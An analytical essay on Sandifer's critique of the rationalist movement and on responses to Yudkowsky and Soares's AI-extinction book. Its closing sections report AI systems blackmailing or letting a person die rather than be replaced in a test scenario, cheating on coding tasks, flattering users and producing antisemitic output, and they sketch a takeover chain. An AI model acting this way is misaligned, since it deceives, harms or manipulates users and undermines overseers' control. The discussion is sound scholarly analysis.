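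The last part of Sandifer's thesis is the hardest to test. If a critic finds a damning sentence in Alexander's work, it counts against him, and if she doesn't, he must have hidden it well. This reasoning resembles that of the physics students in Yudkowsky's example, whose theories of the metal plate could have explained any result. A long search that finds nothing should make a critic somewhat less suspicious, because a writer who is hiding something will occasionally slip up and one with nothing to hide won't. Sandifer's charge that the individual arguments are shoddy is stronger, because a reader can check them one at a time. The Miniver post agrees with her central point but has "quibbles" with some of her particular criticisms.

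Some rationalists are impatient with complaints about style. In the LessWrong discussion of Han's essay, *[Linkpost] Rat Traps by Sheon Han in Asterisk Mag*, one reader says a long piece of writing about you may not be worth a minute of your time. Another asks what the essay is supposed to make them change their minds about. That question is a reasonable reply to a critic who only dislikes the prose, but it doesn't answer Sandifer, who thinks the style leads people to accept bad arguments about real things.

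### Openness to the far right

Sandifer's evidence for a link between rationalism and neoreaction is mostly about who knew, read and paid whom. In her 2016 post on Eruditorum Press, she points out that Yarvin, writing as Moldbug, commented on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky got his start. The neoreactionary Michael Anissimov called his blog More Right, a play on LessWrong. Nick Land put a thinly disguised Scott Alexander, named Alex Scott, into his novella *Phyl-Undhu*. Both Yarvin and Yudkowsky received money from Peter Thiel, the right-wing venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal.

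All of this shows contact, which nobody seriously disputes, but not agreement. Thiel invested in Yarvin's software company and donated to Yudkowsky's institute, which is evidence of Thiel's interests. It would count against Yudkowsky if the money had come with conditions, or if he had changed his views to get it, but Sandifer offers no evidence of either. Some of her examples suggest disagreement. She notes that Moldbug wrote about Yudkowsky in order to reject him, with "the ardor only an ex-believer can muster".

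Yudkowsky clearly rejects neoreaction, and Sandifer accepts that he does. When the news site TechCrunch connected LessWrong with neoreaction in 2013, he replied in the comments that More Right was not an offshoot of LessWrong and that his community had always openly supported the Enlightenment, which neoreactionaries want to undo.

Sandifer's more serious charge is that the community tolerated neoreactionaries. She cites "numerous people" who were active on LessWrong in its busier days. By their account, a significant part of the community was vocally neoreactionary, and a larger part was at least willing to take neoreactionary ideas seriously. LessWrong's own surveys of its readers put neoreactionaries at about 3% or less, though even a group that small could be conspicuous if its members commented often. The share is also surely higher than in the general public, which fits Sandifer's more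 careful statement that the interest was "disproportionate compared to the rest of the world". The surveys counted only people who chose the label for themselves, so they don't measure how many others were willing to listen.

Alexander is the obvious test case because he engaged with neoreaction more than any other prominent rationalist. He first wrote a sympathetic summary of it and then, in 2013, a rebuttal, the Anti-Reactionary FAQ. Sandifer calls the summary one of the better ones. She finds the rebuttal "ridiculously bogged down in tiny details" and says it doesn't criticize the big picture. Seliger (2016), a friendly reader, calls it "over long but relevant" in *The Shipwrecked Mind*. Sandifer has a point about the effect, since people are more likely to remember a vivid summary than a 30,000-word correction. But someone had to check the details, because neoreactionaries, as Alexander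 recalls, wrote 10,000-word essays full of statistics.

Some of his other remarks give her charge more substance. In a 2019 Reddit comment, also quoted on the Miniver blog, he says he finds talk of the Cathedral "tempting". He thinks neoreactionaries flirt with conspiracy theory, but that their theory at least explains something real. So he shares a little of their diagnosis of who holds power, though not their remedy.

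Ten years after the rebuttal, Alexander's *What Ever Happened To Neoreaction?* called the movement "stillborn" and described it as a few hundred people online playing at monarchy. He says it had a few interesting ideas mixed with many terrible ones, and he thinks better movements have taken up the interesting ones. People who want cities to build more housing have adopted the complaint that democracies can't build. Supporters of charter cities, where a country lets a company develop a piece of its land under agreed rules, have kept some of Yarvin's plan for many small competing states. Alexander adds that dictatorship doesn't work, and gives Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine as an example. This doesn't read like the work of a secret neoreactionary, but Sandifer could still object that he is looking for ideas worth keeping in an anti-democratic movement, which is the habit she complains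 about.

Alexander's claim that neoreaction "went nowhere" now looks wrong. In 2022 Sandifer warned Current Affairs that Yarvin had influenced J.D. Vance, who was then running for the Senate. Vance became vice president in January 2025. Alexander is right that Donald Trump's populism was very different from the rule by competent elites that neoreactionaries had wanted, but Yarvin's ideas still reached people with far more power than the readers of a few blogs.

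Finally, Sandifer calls Alexander a "gateway" to fascist ideas. She told Current Affairs that people on the Reddit forum for his blog had posted a well-known white nationalist slogan. In the statement on the Miniver blog, she allows that he may be the innocent speculator he appears to be. She complains that white supremacists exploit his community's tolerance to find recruits, and that he can't plausibly claim not to know.

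In *A grand anticlimax*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2021) responds to the same charge, which he read into the New York Times article, and accepts it in a sense. He writes that if you teach people to think for themselves about important matters, some of them will think bad things, and he judges the benefit worth the risk. This is a good defence of teaching people to reason, but a weaker defence of running a forum, because the host also decides who may stay and what they may post.

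Alexander concedes part of Sandifer's case. In his retrospective he says that neoreactionaries took his interest as a sign of approval and commented on his blog for years, while the movement's enemies drew the same conclusion and harassed him. He tentatively concludes that writing about them wasn't worth it. So his attention attracted them, although he had written to refute them. Nobody has shown how many readers moved to the far right because of his blog, and how many were already moving that way.

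The size of the danger also depends on how many people these writers reach. Sandifer says that Yudkowsky is a household name among Silicon Valley's programmers. The New York Times paints a similar picture, and The Scholar's Stage replies that rationalists have "far, far less influence there" than the newspaper suggests. Neither Sandifer nor The Scholar's Stage gives figures that would settle the question.

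### How rationalists received the book

Sandifer offered free review copies to any rationalist or neoreactionary who wanted to attack the book. She reports in her round-up of the responses on Eruditorum Press that Yudkowsky told people to stop talking about it and referred to it only as "[CENSORED]". She joked that he was at least consistent in how he reacts to basilisks, but asking people not to publicise a book that you think misrepresents you is fairly ordinary behaviour.

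Other rationalists wrote about the book at length despite his request. The Tumblr user nostalgebraist wrote a long series of posts, which Sandifer describes as mixed in its verdict and a thoroughly good read. The posts led her to strengthen a few passages in the manuscript. She called the main review by psybersecurity, who also wrote "Pwning Sandifer", a "good bad review", meaning that it made a serious effort to understand the book and had sensible reasons for not liking it. Ligotti's pessimism so appalled psybersecurity that he called the horror writer "nothing more than pure unadulterated evil".

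A third Tumblr user, socialjusticemunchkin, parodied the book's style in a review of roughly ten parts. The review deliberately omits Part 9 because Moldbug never wrote Part 9c of his *Gentle Introduction to Unqualified Reservations*. The reviewer had probably read the book, and Sandifer seems to have enjoyed the attention.

The book's reputation also put some people off reading it. One reviewer on The StoryGraph, a book-rating site, chose not to read it in college, partly because every discussion of it she knew of suggested that Sandifer had misread the rationalists on purpose. Like Sandifer, the reviewer was trans, a humanities student and interested in *Doctor Who* and mysticism. She saw rationalist culture as queer, hopeful about the future, open to revising beliefs and opposed to messianic authority.

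## Other outside critics, and how the claims about AI have fared

### Looking for mistakes

Other critics tried to refute Yudkowsky, which Sandifer did not set out to do. In 2015 the atheist writer Topher Hallquist accused LessWrong of being "against scientific rationality" and of having "crackpot tendencies". He objected mainly to Yudkowsky's confidence about quantum mechanics, philosophy, nutrition science and cryonics. Alexander answered him at length in *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*.

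Yudkowsky defends the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of an event happens in some branch of reality. Hallquist grants that this is a reasonable view but complains that Yudkowsky never pointed his readers to opposing views. Alexander shows that he did. Yudkowsky warns in the first post of the series that a sizeable group of scientists disagrees, and in a comment he tells readers to check a textbook or ask a physicist they trust. Alexander still finds him "overconfident as heck a lot of the time".

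The exchange about cryonics matters more for Sandifer's case. Hallquist wrote that Yudkowsky is sure it will work. Alexander replied that Yudkowsky has said the opposite and thinks success depends on at least three uncertain steps. He also cited a survey of LessWrong's readers in which people who had signed up for cryonics gave it, on average, a 12% chance of working, lower than the estimate from similar readers who hadn't signed up. Religious believers differ in this respect, since they are normally surer of heaven than people outside the church. Signing up does somewhat resemble Pascal's Wager, but Pascal relied on an infinite reward to outweigh any odds, however long, and 12% is not a tiny chance.

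Hallquist had signed up for cryonics himself, so he shares a hope that Sandifer finds religious. He objects only to how firmly Yudkowsky seems to hold it. Alexander suspected Hallquist of arguing with LessWrong as he had once argued with Christians, by finding errors in the holy book. That method works better against a revelation, which has to be right throughout, than against a collection of arguments, where readers can throw out the bad ones.

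An undergraduate and former fan of Yudkowsky later made a similar complaint about his philosophy. One example concerns "zombies", imaginary beings physically identical to people but without consciousness. Some philosophers think that if zombies are possible, consciousness must be something beyond the physical. Yudkowsky wrote that the standard term for this position is epiphenomenalism. In fact, epiphenomenalism is the stronger claim that consciousness has no effect on the body, and many defenders of zombies reject it. Yudkowsky replied that they are committed to it even if they deny it, because a zombie would talk about consciousness exactly as we do. Even if that argument is good, his account of the terminology is still wrong. The same critic also attacked functional decision theory, which has fared better among academics than this suggests. Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein defended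 it in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals.

### Asking for evidence

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would have goals alien to ours and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They propose making it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful graphics chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

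Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy compares training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but nobody could easily have predicted that the result would be a species that loves ice cream. Developers train AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network so that its answers score better. They expect this to produce preferences that are just as hard to predict.

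Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that the analogy fails. The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds AI tools, so they have a financial stake in the debate, but their argument still deserves an answer. Evolution can change only the genome, which doesn't contain what an animal learns in its lifetime, while gradient descent adjusts the whole network directly. They think this is more like raising a child, who will very probably condemn lending money at interest if everyone around them does.

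Barnett and colleagues' larger complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares let nothing count against the theory. The two cite AI systems that blackmailed, cheated or flattered people as signs of alien drives, but when chatbots behave well, the two answer that developers trained them to sound friendly, so this is poor evidence of what is inside. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings in home-made cookies is plotting to poison the office.

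Probability theory supports part of the complaint. Let H be the theory and E some misbehaviour by a present-day AI. Then:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left side is a weighted average of the two probabilities on the right, so if seeing E would make H more likely, not seeing E must make it less likely. Yudkowsky himself teaches this rule in the Sequences. The rule allows lopsided evidence, so one case of blackmail might raise H a good deal while each ordinary conversation lowers it by almost nothing, though not by exactly nothing. However, the comparison with the cookies leaves out that nobody repeatedly trained the colleague to look generous.

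Barnett and colleagues are also inconsistent, because they call the theory untestable and then argue that the evidence points against it. Their criticism instead shows that two writers accept only the tests that go well for them.

They say the book's method is closer to theology than to science because it relies on long chains of abstract reasoning about all-powerful beings that don't exist, explained through parables and ending in either salvation or doom. The wording could be Sandifer's, but they object to how Yudkowsky argues rather than, as she does, to what he longs for. They also build AI for a living and, unlike Sandifer when she wrote, expect it to become very powerful.

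Collier, a rationalist who worries about superhuman AI herself, makes a similar criticism in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for Asterisk. She finds the book less coherent than Yudkowsky's old blog posts. Her main example is fast takeoff, the idea that AI would go very quickly from below human ability to far above it. The book says humanity gets only one try at making such a machine safe, because nobody can correct it once it is strong enough to win. But if AI improves by stages, engineers can learn from the weaker systems first. Collier says the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky told her that his argument doesn't depend on fast takeoff. She disagrees, and it is hard to see how he could be so certain of the outcome without it.

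Collier also points out that in 2006 Yudkowsky assumed people would design AI by hand, and concluded that its values would go badly wrong. Developers now grow AI from data instead, and he cites this as a reason to expect the same outcome. She thinks he has stopped revising his beliefs, though he taught others to revise theirs. This is nearly the reverse of Sandifer's horror reading, in which following Yudkowsky's method leads somewhere monstrous. Collier thinks he would have ended up less sure if he had kept following it.

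### Scholars of religion, and the TESCREAL argument

Geraci found a religion in writing about AI before Sandifer did. *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) identifies three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: people feel alienated in this world, want a heavenly one to replace it, and expect purified bodies to live in. Geraci finds all three in popular books on robotics and AI. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) traces the expectation that people will upload their minds into machines to this religious tradition. His leading examples are the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Yudkowsky's early hopes fit the pattern well. The 2025 book fits it less well, because in the future it warns about, everyone dies and no one receives a purified body.

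The anthropologist Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017) considers the basilisk's debt to older religious arguments. It treats the expectation of a superintelligence with a will of its own as "implicit religion", a religious pattern in beliefs that their holders would call secular. Most LessWrong readers would call their beliefs secular. In the forum's 2016 survey, 84% of those who answered the question held no religious views. In 2024, Noema's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* called the comparison with religion trite.

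Of the outside critics, Watkins (2025) writes most like Sandifer in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a review of the book for the New Statesman. He draws on the literary critic Frank Kermode, who argued that people invent endings for the world because they live in the middle of history and want it to have a shape. He contrasts Yudkowsky's AI, which he sees as only "God as the biggest and most powerful superhero", with the philosopher Simone Weil's God, who withdrew from the universe to leave room for it.

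Watkins thinks that Yudkowsky's real subject is death. After his brother Yehuda died in 2004, aged nineteen, Yudkowsky wrote that no sentient being deserves to die. Watkins's account of his motives is better supported than Sandifer's, because Yudkowsky has written openly about hating death. Watkins is as scornful of the movement as she is, but he admits that he can't tell whether AI will one day kill us all.

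Other critics focus more on politics. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres introduced the label TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including rationalism (the R), transhumanism, which aims to take people beyond the limits of the body, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, much of the drive to build human-level AI is based on ideas rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that the old prejudices survive in the movement to build such AI, and that companies use talk of "safety" to avoid answering for the harm they do now.

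In 2016 Sandifer distinguished Yudkowsky's beliefs from neoreaction and connected the two circles through personal contacts. Gebru and Torres don't rely on such contacts, because they regard rationalism itself as part of a political inheritance. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) describes how Torres left evangelical Christianity, found in transhumanism something to fill "a religion-shaped hole", and later left that too. Torres calls this bundle of ideologies a secular religion with rival accounts of the end times, and sees people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up as factions of the same movement, because both hope eventually to settle the galaxy.

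The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan attacked the TESCREAL label in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* and thinks it hides the disagreement that matters. Brennan told Religion News Service that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects AI to change the world roughly as the internet did. But many people who work on AI safety expect it either to kill everyone or to make them immortal. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and says it ignores much of AI's history.

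Brennan has the stronger argument on policy. A government deciding whether to restrict AI gains little from learning that both sides would like to live in space. Transhumanism does have eugenic roots, since Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was an outspoken eugenicist, but showing that a particular rationalist holds his views today takes separate evidence. Torres has a stronger case about influence. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in human-level AI and called him "critical in the decision" to start the company. That is stronger evidence of Yudkowsky's influence than anything in Sandifer's dispute with The Scholar's Stage.

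### Does it matter if a belief looks religious?

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a belief because of where it came from. A chemist who dreams the structure of a molecule may still be right about it. On this view, Sandifer and Geraci could be right about everything that drew people to Yudkowsky's ideas without having an argument against the ideas themselves.

Yudkowsky is less willing to excuse believers from questions about where their beliefs came from. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, another essay in the Sequences, he calls the genetic fallacy a very strange idea for a fallacy. His example is the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves we trust because we understand the program that produces them, although we can't check all the positions it searches. He asks what could tell us how reliable a belief is, if not its causes. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*,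 gives a more everyday example. He believes that his friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it.

Whether a belief's cause counts against it depends on the kind of cause. The psychology paper *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* describes "process debunking", in which a critic rejects a belief as unjustified because it came from a defective process, such as wishful thinking. This gives Sandifer her best answer to the charge of fallacy. If people hold a belief because it consoles or frightens them, they would hold it whether or not it was true, so its popularity is little evidence that it is true.

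Suppose, to use invented numbers, that you give a forecast a 20% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4, before you learn that many clever people accept it. If clever people are ten times as likely to accept such a forecast when it is true as when it is false, the odds become 10 to 4, or about 71%. If the forecast is so gripping that they are only 1.2 times as likely to accept it when it is true, the odds become 1.2 to 4, or about 23%.

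Showing that the believers are gripped therefore lowers your estimate from 71% to 23%, but not below the 20% you started from. To go below 20%, you need evidence about AI.

Consolation also explains Yudkowsky's history poorly. Collier recounts that Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to build a superhuman AI, then turned against the project because he thought it might be catastrophic. If he believed only what comforted him, he would have kept to the first plan. The motives Kermode describes, fear and the wish for a meaningful ending, are harder to rule out.

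People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong, so perhaps a new prediction of it should start with very low odds. This is a reasonable starting point, but it depends on comparing the prediction with the right type. A flood destroys the world in Genesis, and nobody counts that against forecasts of rising seas, because climate scientists have a record of correct predictions. In the EA Forum discussion *The AI Messiah*, one defender of AI safety work argues that a surface likeness shouldn't outweigh your own reasoning, and that the community reasons better than most. The first point is sound, but members of any sect would say the second about themselves, so outsiders will want to see the community's predictions.

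The comparison with religion is also useful to people with money at stake. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. The suspect had cited Yudkowsky as an influence. Yudkowsky and many other AI safety advocates condemned the attack. Andreessen, who favours building AI quickly, blamed "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult", but whether they are a cult has no bearing on what AI will do.

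### "Purely science fiction"

In May 2022 Sandifer told Current Affairs that Yudkowsky's account of AI "has nothing to do with anything that is actually happening in AI research". She called it "purely science fiction", though pretty good science fiction. She was judging the AI of that time, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

She has a point about genre. Three chapters of the 2025 book tell the story of an invented AI named Sable, and Watkins thinks they are the best chapters. But a story can contain a serious forecast, and readers still have to compare that forecast with what happens.

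By 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares could list AI systems that had resorted to blackmail or chosen to let a person die rather than be replaced. The choice to let someone die came in a hypothetical scenario that the AI company Anthropic had constructed. Such tests show what a system can do under pressure, but not how often it would do the same in ordinary use.

Barnett and colleagues go through the rest of the list, much of which comes from ordinary use. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". An update to OpenAI's ChatGPT made it flatter users excessively.

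Barnett and colleagues answer that such behaviour is rare and that most chatbots never turn antisemitic. Collier likewise calls open hostility from ChatGPT vanishingly rare. But she also says it has 700 million weekly users, and at that scale even a rare fault reaches many people.

Sandifer's statement is therefore out of date. Engineers now observe misbehaving AI systems and try to fix them, and Yudkowsky was worrying about machines with the wrong goals long before anyone could observe them. The flattery is also a problem for Barnett and colleagues' claim that "you do get what you train for", because OpenAI trained a sycophant without wanting one. Barnett and colleagues could reply that training which rewards pleasing answers will produce flattery, but that would mean developers don't always know what they are training for.

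But Barnett and colleagues are right that such behaviour looks more human than alien. They point out that Hitler was a real person, and people have always cheated and flattered. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted something much stranger. The resemblance to humans is only mildly reassuring, because a superhumanly intelligent person with selfish aims would be dangerous too, as one reader of the Mechanize essay remarked.

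The cases also bear on whether developers can make AI safe by trial and error, as Barnett and colleagues expect. OpenAI noticed the flattery and withdrew the update, which is how trial and error should work. But engineers take longer to find and correct failures that a model hides.

None of this shows that Yudkowsky is right about extinction. For him to be right, much more powerful systems would have to keep such habits, developers would have to fail to correct them, and the systems would have to gain enough power to defeat everyone and then use it to kill everyone. If each of these four steps has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 41% (0.8⁴). At 50% each, it is about 6%. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that disaster has more than one route, so multiplying along a single chain understates its probability. But he can be nearly certain of extinction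 only if he is nearly certain how machines that nobody has yet built will behave, and the incidents of 2025 are evidence mainly about the first two steps.
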